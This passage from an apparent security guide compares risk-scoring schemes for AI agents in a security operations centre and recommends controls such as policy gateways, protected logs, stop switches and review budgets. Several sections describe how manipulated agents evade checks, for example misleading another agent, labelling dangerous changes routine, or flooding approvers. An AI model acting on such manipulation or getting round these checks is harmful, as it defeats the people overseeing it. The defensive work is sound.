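| Impact: the most harm one bad event could plausibly do | Isolation, rate limits and easy rollback contain it | Between the two | It spreads fast and is hard to roll back |

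Assessors should raise the criticality score for anything in the control plane, such as identity or security policy. They should also rescore a system when it changes materially or its contract comes up for renewal.

The paper's example of a high-risk system is an agent that can change identity and access policies in production, much like the access approver. It scores 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact. The paper gives the total as 48, but those scores multiply to 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The paper also calls its scale "five-point" but lists only three values, so 48 may be left over from an earlier version. 48 also appears in a preview, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). A company that compares its agents with this example should use 54.

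The Cloud Security Alliance describes its low, medium and high tiers by their consequences, from minor and easily reversed errors to severe or catastrophic harm. The web edition of the paper gives no cut-off scores separating the tiers. Gamut publishes cut-offs for a separate agent score, ACRS, which also runs up to 81. It counts 9 to 36.99 as medium and 37 to 81 as high. If a company applied these cut-offs to CBRA, the only possible high scores would be 54 and 81.

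### ARC goes by the highest of twelve scores

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC) by Liu and colleagues is the scheme that gives a group of agents its highest member's tier. For a single agent, the assessor scores twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
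| Decision scope | One task | One function or domain | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Independent actions | Chained workflows | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or modifies content | Executes full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third parties |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
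| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or nonsensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference |
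| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

The assessor also chooses an autonomy level from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. Three rules then set the tier:

- **Tier 3, high risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5.
- **Tier 2, medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels L3 and L4 also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
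- **Tier 1, low risk:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The average never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues write that it helps to separate low from medium risk. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1. If any dimension scores 2 or 3, that score has already put the agent in tier 2 or 3.

An agent's highest score determines its tier. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. In one of their examples, an agent that advises on decisions averages only 1.42 but goes into tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

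The rules put almost no agents in tier 1, because an agent that remembers anything during a session or reads any internal data is in at least tier 2. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents and put none in tier 1, not even a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept or ignore. Practically every SOC agent will therefore be in tier 2 or 3.

### Three agents under both schemes

Scoring part of the invented fleet requires some assumptions:

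- The log summariser reads every security log, including passwords and personal data. Only SOC staff and the firewall agent can read its tickets, and a ticket that names an employee waits for an analyst's approval. Its forgotten administrator role is gone.
- The endpoint responder isolates office computers. The endpoint platform excludes critical machines and stops the agent after 20 isolations until a person lets it continue.
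- The firewall agent can add, disable and delete rules on every firewall, and an engineer approves each change.

All three agents keep what they read only until a task ends. They are all at ARC's level L4 because each needs a person's approval at set points. The tiers for CBRA use Gamut's cut-offs.

| Factor | Log summariser | Endpoint responder | Firewall agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRA criticality | 2: staff can read logs themselves | 2: staff can isolate computers themselves | 3: sets security policy |
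| CBRA autonomy | 2: some tickets need approval | 2: stops after 20 isolations | 2: acts after approval |
| CBRA permission | 2: reads sensitive data | 2: makes one kind of change | 3: changes production policy |
| CBRA impact | 2: could expose any log within the SOC | 1: small batches, easy release | 3: could open the whole network |
| **CBRA score and tier** | **16, medium** | **8, low** | **54, high** |
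| ARC autonomy | 2: people can intervene | 2: people can intervene | 1: a person approves every change |
| ARC decision scope | 1: one ticket | 1: one computer | 2: the network |
| ARC temporal coupling | 2: another agent acts on its tickets | 1: separate isolations | 2: acts on another agent's tickets |
| ARC action authority | 2: writes tickets | 2: isolates only | 3: carries out any rule change |
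| ARC system reach | 2: SIEM and ticketing | 1: endpoint platform | 2: ticketing and firewalls |
| ARC blast radius | 2: the SOC | 2: up to 20 users at a time | 3: the company |
| ARC persistence | 2: one task | 2: one task | 2: one task |
| ARC reversibility | 2: staff can delete a ticket, but people may have read it | 1: staff can release computers | 3: an intruder may remain inside |
| ARC control authority | 1: directs no agents | 1: directs no agents | 1: directs no agents |
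| ARC data sensitivity | 3: all security logs | 2: device alerts | 2: network layout |
| ARC aggregation risk | 3: can infer secrets from many logs | 1: none | 1: none |
| ARC data egress paths | 1: tickets only | 1: isolation commands only | 2: rules and ticket replies |
| **ARC total and average** | **23, 1.92** | **17, 1.42** | **24, 2.00** |
| **ARC tier** | **3** | **2** | **3** |

CBRA separates the three agents and puts them in a sensible order. ARC puts the log summariser in the same tier as the firewall agent.

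Another assessor could reasonably score the summariser differently. It copies log text into tickets, which might count as moving data between trust zones and raise its permission score to 3. Exposing every log might count as a high impact. Together, these changes would raise the summariser's CBRA score from 16 to 36, just below Gamut's high-risk threshold.

The firewall agent's approval step also affects its autonomy level differently in CBRA and ARC. CBRA's description of medium autonomy includes agents that act with approvals, while in ARC an agent has low autonomy if a person approves every action.

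### How multiplying can hide high privilege

If the company limits the firewall agent to drafting rules that an engineer enters by hand, the agent's CBRA autonomy score falls from 2 to 1. This halves its total score from 54 to 27 and moves it from high risk to medium.

The lower score is misleading if nobody has narrowed the agent's credential, because the credential would still let it rewrite every firewall rule. Under Gamut's cut-offs, an agent that scores 1 on any factor can't reach the top tier, because the other three factors can raise its score to 27 at most.

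The Cloud Security Alliance presents this sensitivity as an advantage because a small improvement in one factor can greatly lower the total score. That gives an agent's owner a reason to make improvements, but an approval step that nobody has tested should not halve the score. The factors also overlap. Assessors judge impact in light of the permissions and autonomy they have already scored, and rate limits appear in the descriptions of both autonomy and impact, so one limit may lower the total twice.

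The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping the four separate scores alongside their product, because systems with the same product can have very different risks. As a further precaution, a company could put every agent that scores 3 for both permission and impact in the top tier, whatever the product of its scores.

### How the highest score removes the order

ARC avoids this problem, since a low autonomy score cannot offset a 3 elsewhere. It also flags the log summariser's access to sensitive data, but it does not help the security manager decide whether to review the summariser or the firewall agent first.

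The averages barely separate the two agents either. The firewall agent's total is 24 and the summariser's is 23, so a one-point change on one dimension would make them equal. An average also gives remembering more between tasks the same weight as being able to open the company's network.

Adding safeguards may not lower an agent's tier. If the company removes passwords and personal data from the logs, the summariser's data sensitivity falls to 2, but the agent stays in tier 3 because it can still infer secrets from many records. Limiting the firewall agent to temporary blocks also leaves it in tier 3 as long as a wrong block could affect the whole company.

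Liu and colleagues consider whether their rule is too restrictive and might discourage useful tools. They answer that identifying a serious risk early gives developers time to add safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for strict minimum controls on every agent in tier 3, but the manager still needs a way to rank agents within the tier, such as by the most harmful action each agent's credential permits.

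### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes without giving them a score:

| Scope | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1: no agency | Reads data and follows fixed steps after a person starts it |
| 2: prescribed agency | Makes changes, but a person approves every important action |
| 3: supervised agency | Acts without further approval after a person starts it |
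| 4: full agency | Starts its own work in response to events and acts without approval |

AWS distinguishes what an agent may do from how independently it acts, but both rise together across its four scopes, from none to limited, high and full. An agent that is allowed to do a lot but has little independence therefore fits none of them.

The firewall agent belongs in scope 2 because an engineer approves its changes. AWS's example for scope 2 is an agent that asks before sending a meeting invitation. The endpoint responder fits scope 4 best because an alert starts it and it isolates computers without asking for approval, even though it can isolate only 20 office computers before it must stop. Ranking by scope would put the responder above the firewall agent, the reverse of CBRA's order.

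The log summariser fits none of the scopes well. As in scope 1, it cannot change the systems whose logs it reads, but it starts work whenever new logs arrive, as in scope 4.

AWS designed the matrix to help companies choose controls, and it is better suited to that than to ranking agents. For example, AWS recommends that people who approve a scope 2 agent's actions use multi-factor authentication, and that their approvals expire after a set time. Both are sensible protections for the firewall agent wherever it ranks.

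### Singapore's framework

Singapore's minister for digital development launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists factors for assessing a use of agents but has no formula:

| Factors that affect the harm | Factors that affect its likelihood |
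|---|---|
| How much error the work can tolerate | How freely the agent plans its work |
| Access to sensitive data | How complex the task is |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Whether it can make changes, and how many kinds | Whether an outside party supplies or operates it |
| How easily people can reverse the changes | How complex the whole system is |

External systems appear on both sides because an agent can send data to them and receive an attacker's instructions from them. CBRA and ARC do not score exposure to untrusted text separately, so this list is a useful supplement for a SOC.

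The framework includes a case study from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos tiered its IT tickets instead of its agents. It judged each type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions.

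Under these rules, people would do the work of both the firewall agent and the access approver. But Dayos's lowest tier includes password resets and access requests. These are low-risk for most accounts, though resetting an administrator's password could give an attacker control of the identity system. A company that copies the method should consider whose account it is as well as the type of request.

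### OWASP's score for flaws in agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, developed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Assessors use it to score one vulnerability in an agent at a time.

The calculation starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds an "uplift" for features that could make the flaw more dangerous in an agent:

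uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total score for ten features, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection.

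In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's features add up to 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives 7.1, in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). OWASP concludes that in such cases, limiting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory helps more than fixing the flaw.

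Scoring each flaw separately helps in deciding what to repair, but is less useful for ranking a fleet. The log summariser would have a score for each known flaw and none for the mistakes it makes by itself. The tools score runs from 0 for read-only tools to 1 for broad, powerful ones, yet it counts no more than the score for natural language. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, raising the tools score from 0 to 1 adds only about half a point, although the CVSS score covers some of the extra harm that powerful tools make possible.

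The scores also cluster near the top. All ten of OWASP's worked examples assume weak or no protection. Seven fall in the critical band, which starts at 9.0, and the other three are rated high.

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores across findings, because the difference in harm between a 5 and a 6 may not be the same as between a 9 and a 10. It recommends treating scores within a band as equal. Its project team is also developing decision trees to accompany the scores, so that assessors can set priorities by answering questions about their own situation.

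### Why the products do not measure risk

OWASP's warning applies to the other schemes too. Their scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distance between values. An impact of 3 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has established that it is one and a half times as bad.

Multiplying numbers makes sense when they are real quantities, such as errors per year and the cost of each error. A CBRA score of 54 does not mean an agent is likely to do more than three times as much harm as one that scores 16, although the Cloud Security Alliance's press release for CBRA (2025) describes a composite score that "quantifies the potential consequences of failure or misuse".

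The order can also depend on which numbers stand for low, medium and high. Compare the firewall agent that only drafts rules but still has a powerful credential with an invented agent that issues customer refunds on its own:

| Agent | Criticality, autonomy, permission, impact | Product if high = 3 | Product if high = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall agent that drafts rules | High, low, high, high | 27 | 125 |
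| Refund agent | High, high, medium, medium | 36 | 100 |

Low is 1 and medium is 2 in both columns. The assessor's judgements are the same, but the agents swap places because the number for "high" has changed. AIVSS has a similar weakness because its formula adds up ten ordinal scores before the point where OWASP's warning about averages applies.

Defenders of simple scores can reply that a security manager needs a consistent ranking, not an exact measurement. An older OWASP guide, the *Risk Rating Methodology*, advises that low, medium or high is generally precise enough for estimating how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that tiers are useful because crossing a definite threshold triggers stronger precautions. It was writing about developers of advanced AI, but a SOC also needs to know when an agent requires stricter controls.

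The defence is strongest when one agent scores at least as high as another on every factor. In the CBRA scores above, the firewall agent scores at least as high as the log summariser on all four factors, and the summariser scores at least as high as the endpoint responder on all four. Any formula whose total rises when a factor rises will rank these agents in the same order, so the order does not depend on multiplication. The drafting agent and the refund agent each score higher than the other on at least one factor. A manager should compare such a pair directly instead of relying on their multiplied scores.

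Tiers are more sensitive than rankings to how a formula weights its inputs. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored the same agents with two formulas that used different weights. The resulting rankings were fairly similar (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order), but the formulas assigned the same risk label, out of five, only 46% of the time. The paper recommends using its score to decide what to examine first and to notice changes, but not to certify an agent automatically. If a tier decides which controls an agent gets, a person should check the agents close to the tier's boundaries.

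### Whether anyone has tested the scores

There appears to be no published evidence that agents with higher CBRA, ARC or AIVSS scores cause more incidents or worse ones. The Cloud Security Alliance illustrates CBRA with invented cases, and Liu and colleagues describe their seven profiles as illustrative. OWASP limits the credit for strong protection to 33% and calls that limit provisional until companies report how well their protections work.

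*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an inventory of simulated agents, mostly from finance. An agent that reads audit logs scores 3.2 and falls in the lowest tier, while one that executes trades scores 35.2. This order is plausible, but the scores depend on the values the researchers assigned to each agent. ARC would put the same log reader in its top tier if the logs contained regulated data, and a simulation cannot show which scheme is right.

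The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for its latest list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. That list ranks types of risk rather than agents. Testing a ranking of agents the same way would require records of what each agent could access, which public incident reports rarely include.

A company could test a scheme on its own agents, but counting only incidents might mislead it. If the top-ranked agents cause few incidents because they get the most oversight, the ranking will seem to have overstated their risk. The company should also count the harmful actions that reviewers or technical limits stopped, and estimate how much damage each would have done.

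There also appears to be no published test of whether two people give the same agent the same CBRA or ARC scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in interpretation can change ARC's results. In one of their own examples, an agent carries out purchases and payments, but they give it 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. A score of 3, which their rubric gives for full authority to execute transactions, would move the agent from tier 2 to tier 3.

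The nearest evidence comes from Shang and colleagues, who had three people independently label samples of agents' behaviour. Their agreement on whether an action was safe was 0.759 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The raters judged one action at a time, using instructions that the team had refined. Agreement on a whole agent is probably harder to reach, because assessors must also establish its permissions and imagine the worst it could do.

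In *AgentStripes* (2026), AI models rate how mature an agent's safeguards are. The scheme compares ratings across repeated runs and different models, and labels any rating with an alpha (a measure of agreement) below 0.667 as experimental. A SOC could run a similar check by having two people score the same ten agents separately before discussing them. If they disagree about the firewall agent's permission score, they should first test what its credential allows, since one of them may have the facts wrong.

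## Turning a rank into monitoring, permissions and review

A rank is useful only if it changes how the organisation runs the agent. In the invented fleet, the access approver and the firewall agent are in the top tier, and the log summariser and the endpoint responder in the middle. An agent that draws monthly charts from closed tickets would fit in the lowest tier.

Published guidance is consistent that controls should get stricter at higher tiers, but differs on where each control should begin. Liu and colleagues list audit logs for every agent, but a stop switch only from their middle tier up. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs for agents that combine high autonomy with powerful tools. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends protecting logs from any agent they monitor.

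Every agent should have a stop switch and a reliable log, whatever its tier. These controls take little effort to provide, and the organisation will need them if it has ranked an agent too low, as it nearly did with the log summariser's forgotten administrator role. Human attention is more limited, so the amount an agent gets should depend on its tier. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a set of controls for company agents, requires approval only before high-consequence actions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about smaller companies, recommends giving an agent more autonomy only when the controls on it become stronger.

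Each entry below starts with the source that recommends the control, or with "Inference" if no source does. The sources group agents differently, and some do not use tiers, so the tier given for each control is partly inference.

| Area | Every agent | Middle tier adds | Top tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reid and colleagues: an ID for each running copy | Nothing more | AWS: proof that the agent is the approved one |
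| Permissions | AWS: a check outside the model on every tool call | Inference: enforced caps on how much it can change | Australian Cyber Security Centre: temporary credentials for privileged actions |
| Logging | AWS: records the agent cannot alter | AWS: the reasoning behind its actions | Inference: a second copy beyond the reach of any account it controls |
| Monitoring | Inference: an alert when the check blocks a call | *The Integrator Advantage*: people check a sample of its actions | Gartner (2026): continuous monitoring |
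| Approval | OpenAI: before its access grows | Inference: before it exceeds a cap | Australian Cyber Security Centre: before any high-impact action |
| Testing | Gartner: basic functional and security tests | Inference: attempts to get past its caps | Liu and colleagues: validation by an outside party |
| Stopping | OpenAI: separate ways to stop it and to revoke its credentials | Gartner: an automatic stop when it crosses a threshold | *The CASE Framework*: timed drills every quarter |
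| Recovery | Inference: written steps for undoing its changes | Gartner: rapid rollback | Inference: a way back in that it cannot block |

Two of the top-tier inferences come from the access approver's unusual power over other accounts. The approver may not have permission to edit the logs today, but it could grant that permission to another account. It could also remove every administrator who might repair the damage. The second copy of the logs and one emergency administrator account therefore need to be outside the identity system the approver works on.

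### Checking each action outside the model

A policy check runs in a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the gateway looks for a rule that lets this agent perform this operation with these values, and rejects the call if there is none. The gateway enforces fixed rules, so text that misleads the model does not change which calls the gateway allows.

The gateway has to check every call, because a decision made at the start of a session can go out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that sorts support tickets and keeps relying on the permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of its components can then use account-management functions that should require a new check.

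According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), an attacker who keeps adapting and retrying will almost always get past guardrails that depend on a model, while a sound policy check still works even if the model is easily fooled. The attacks that still succeed mostly use harmful actions that the policy permits.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and tests them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks. Without a defence, attacks on two models succeeded in 44% to 47% of banking tests and 59% to 71% of workplace chat tests. With the checks, none of the attacks the benchmark counts ran in either set. But attackers could still divert payments to the user's existing payees, which the benchmark does not count. The firewall agent has a similar gap if its policy lets it block any single outside address, because an attacker could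 get it to block a supplier's address.

Some tools are too general for a policy to assess. *LEANGUARD* (2026) stops any call whose effect it cannot model, such as a general shell command, which can do almost anything on a computer. On one benchmark, such tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped. Security staff use shell commands constantly, so blocking them would make some agents much less useful. A SOC can often replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that blocks a single address for an hour.

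The check may still be necessary with more capable models. On the same benchmark, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against an unguarded model with 0.8 billion parameters and 74.4% of the time against an unguarded one with 9 billion. Both models are small by current standards, so this is only weak evidence about the models a SOC would use.

### Temporary credentials and protected logs

The gateway can also keep powerful credentials away from the agent. For example, once an engineer approves a new firewall rule, the gateway can obtain a short-lived token and attach it to the request, so the token never appears in the text the model reads. An attacker who takes over the agent between changes then has no firewall credential to steal.

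If the gateway writes the log too, the agent never needs access to the log store. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approvals and policy decisions, and the result. Many agents fall well short of this. *AgentRiskBOM* scored groups of agents on how auditable they were, and even the best group, coding agents, averaged 34.6 out of 100.

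Guidance from AWS and SANS recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can change, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. For the log summariser, this would create a permanent second copy of any password in the security logs. OpenAI instead advises keeping references and details of decisions while minimising sensitive content. The summariser's log should therefore record which entries the agent read but not their text, provided the original entries are also protected from changes.

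### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Staff need one procedure for stopping an agent and another for revoking its credentials. Revoking a credential leaves current work running, and stopping a task may leave a token valid if another service already has it, as OpenAI points out.

AWS and SANS recommend acting on four layers at once: revoking credentials and ending sessions; blocking outbound traffic; disabling tools and preserving the agent's state; and restricting data while increasing logging. These steps would not undo what the access approver had already done, so an attacker it had made an administrator would keep that role. The SOC also has to remove every role the approver granted since the problem began, then check what the recipients did with them.

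Stopping an agent completely is sometimes the wrong response. If the endpoint responder behaves oddly during a real attack, the SOC could make it ask for approval before each isolation. AWS recommends building in a way to reduce an agent's autonomy automatically like this, so that work continues while people investigate.

Drills test whether these measures work. *The CASE Framework* calls for quarterly drills, with a record of how long each one took. The security manager can also use these times to estimate how much harm an agent could do before it is stopped.

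### A production design for critical infrastructure

Microsoft engineers have published an example of these controls working together. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system that governs more than 20 agents working on a large cloud provider's network. Each request has to pass five layers of authorisation:

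1. **Platform:** the requester must belong to an approved security group.
2. **Tool:** an agent may, for example, use the service that maps the network but not the one that reaches devices.
3. **Function:** within the mapping service, it may look up a device but not update its configuration.
4. **Parameter:** it may not enter certain values, such as the name of a production environment.
5. **Context:** it may act only during an active incident, for example, and on no more than 10 devices.

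Any layer can block an agent's request. The agent also acts on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person is allowed to do.

The approval rules get stricter as the risk of a change rises. Agents have standing permission to read data and diagnose faults. Configuration changes require elevated access that lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can make them only through a playbook that people have already reviewed and tested. High-risk production changes need approval from several people for each operation, and agents cannot start that process.

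Malik and colleagues argue that an unpredictable system should never authorise its own high-risk actions, however good its record. This argument does not fully justify barring an agent from starting approval requests, because asking for approval is different from giving it. But the bar also stops the agent from flooding approvers with requests or writing persuasive text for them to read.

In eight months of use, the team recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The refusals were needed because agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope when the models hallucinated abilities.

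The absence of unauthorised changes is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that no changes were harmful. If an agent chose the wrong playbook and had permission to run it, the change would count as authorised. The team also evaluated its own design, without a comparison system.

The restrictions seem to leave room for automation. In a companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) reports that agents resolved over 90% of incidents in common categories without human help. Common faults are presumably the easiest to write playbooks for, so the figure may not apply to unfamiliar attacks.

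The design has two limitations that matter for a SOC. It requires the person an agent acts for to have an active session, but that person may not be logged in when an attack starts at 3 a.m., so the endpoint responder would need a narrow exception for isolating laptops at night. The design also doesn't fully address agents that act on each other's output, so it would not by itself stop the log summariser from misleading the firewall agent.

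### The first 30 days of monitoring

Monitoring software often looks for departures from normal behaviour, but a new agent has no record of what is normal. The guidance from AWS and SANS, published in September 2026, recommends instrumenting the highest-risk agents first and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Software built around human behaviour works poorly for agents because it flags their ordinary bursts of activity as suspicious.

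This order is sensible, but as Help Net Security points out, the highest-risk agents keep running while the data is collected. The main protection during that month is a gateway that rejects any call that no rule permits, because it works without past data. Caps, human approval and simple alerts for events that are always worth checking, such as a new administrator, also work from the first day.

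The organisation can also give an agent less freedom during the month. The firewall agent could draft rules for engineers to enter by hand, but the SOC would need to collect more data once the agent starts making changes itself. If an agent is already in use, the manager should first check its recent actions, because if an attacker is manipulating it, the software will learn to treat the attacker's activity as normal.

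Thirty days may also be too short for agents that matter most in emergencies. If the endpoint responder isolates two laptops in a quiet month, isolating 15 during a real attack will look abnormal, and software that automatically suspends abnormal agents would stop it during the attack. Its unusual activity should alert an analyst instead, while the cap of 20 isolations limits the damage. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends adapting baselines as agents change, and containing some behaviour automatically while leaving the rest to people.

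### Whether to start with an inventory or the powerful credentials

Experts disagree about what an organisation should do first if it already has agents running. OpenAI starts its checklist with an inventory of every agent, then ranks them by potential impact. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at Gartner, said in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that security tools should be able to discover all the agents in an environment at any time. The reason to start with an inventory is that an organisation cannot rank agents it has not found, and those may be the most dangerous.

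Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that teams do not need a complete inventory to begin. He sees an agent as a familiar problem, a new identity with broad credentials and no defined role. He thinks enforcing one boundary this quarter is better than having a perfect policy next year. Illumio sells software that enforces such boundaries, but starting without a complete inventory is reasonable because staff can create agents faster than a security team can list them.

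The disagreement matters most if unknown agents hold powerful credentials, and the organisation can check much of this without a full inventory. Its identity system, firewalls and endpoint platform already list their administrator accounts, a much shorter list than one of every agent in the company. The security manager can ask who or what uses each account, and restrict or disable any that nobody can explain. This finds unknown agents running under powerful accounts but misses forgotten tokens in files, which take longer to trace.

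The manager should therefore start with the powerful credentials and build the inventory at the same time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry. The inventory would then not depend on staff remembering to report their agents, because unregistered agents would not work. Applying this rule to every system on the first day could break useful agents, so the manager should apply it first to the firewalls, endpoint platform and identity system.

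Each entry also needs an owner. Ben Beath of the technology company Avanade told IT Brew that no agent at the company should go live without a named person to contact if it breaks. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the agent should answer for the outcome, and the head of security should answer for what it can access and how quickly staff can stop it.

### Dividing a week of review time

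Suppose the invented fleet makes 2,000 changes a week, from new tickets to firewall rules, and a person needs three minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a week, but the SOC has only 40 hours for review.

If only the 200 changes that have the widest effects or are hardest to reverse need human approval, approving them takes 10 hours. In the other 30 hours, reviewers can check 600 of the remaining 1,800 changes, or one in three, after they are made.

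Reviewing a random third of an agent's changes is a good way to find repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times in a week, the chance that the sample misses all ten is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. But the sample will miss a single disastrous change two times out of three, so the most dangerous changes need approval beforehand.

The sample should also include a larger share of the changes made by higher-ranked agents. If 300 of the 1,800 changes come from the firewall agent and the access approver, checking them all takes 15 hours. The remaining 15 hours are enough to check 300 of the other 1,500 changes, or one in five.

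The gateway should pick the 200 changes using rules written by people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises against letting an agent decide when it needs approval, since a manipulated agent could describe a dangerous change as routine. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes a fixed budget for approval requests, so that an attacker cannot wear the reviewer down with repeated requests. In the example, when an agent reaches its daily limit, the gateway could pause it and alert the SOC.

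Forty hours is roughly one person's working week, so somebody else has to be on call for urgent approvals at night. The estimate also leaves out the time staff spend quietly correcting agents' work, which *The Integrator Advantage* calls "botsitting" and recommends measuring. If analysts spend ten hours a week rewriting the log summariser's tickets, overseeing the agent takes more time than the review schedule shows.

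The division can change as evidence builds up. AWS recommends recording what an agent proposed, what the reviewer decided and what happened next. If the record is good for one kind of change, such as blocking a single address for an hour, the SOC can move that change from prior approval to sampling. Some changes, including granting administrator roles, should always require prior approval, because one error could do more harm than all the saved review time is worth.

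### When to rank an agent again

A rank describes an agent as it was when somebody assessed it. Any of these events should reopen it:

- **A new tool**, including one that a vendor adds in an update.
- **A new credential or role**, including one that the agent gains through a shared account.
- **A new model**, since it may behave differently with the same permissions. AWS recommends testing again after changes to the agent's prompts too.
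- **A new data source**, especially one that holds secrets or contains text from outsiders.
- **A new link to another agent**, such as permission to write to a queue that the firewall agent reads.
- **An incident**, including a harmful action that the gateway blocked or a reviewer refused.

The organisation cannot rely on people to report every change to an agent. *The CASE Framework* proposes an automatic check before deployment that compares an agent's tools and its links to other agents with what its owner declared. A vendor's update may bypass that check, so the gateway should also compare the current list of tools with the approved one every day and block any new tool until someone reviews it.

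After an incident, the security manager should restrict the agent before reassessing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Other agents with the same tool, model or credential may have the same weakness, so the manager should also review their ranks.

Most reviews will be short because most changes leave the worst case unchanged. If the endpoint responder gets a new model, the platform still stops it after 20 isolations, and a round of tests may be enough. But if an update gives the responder a tool that runs scripts on any computer, including the domain controllers, the responder can take over the identity system. It then belongs in the top tier, and the tool should stay off until that tier's controls are in place.
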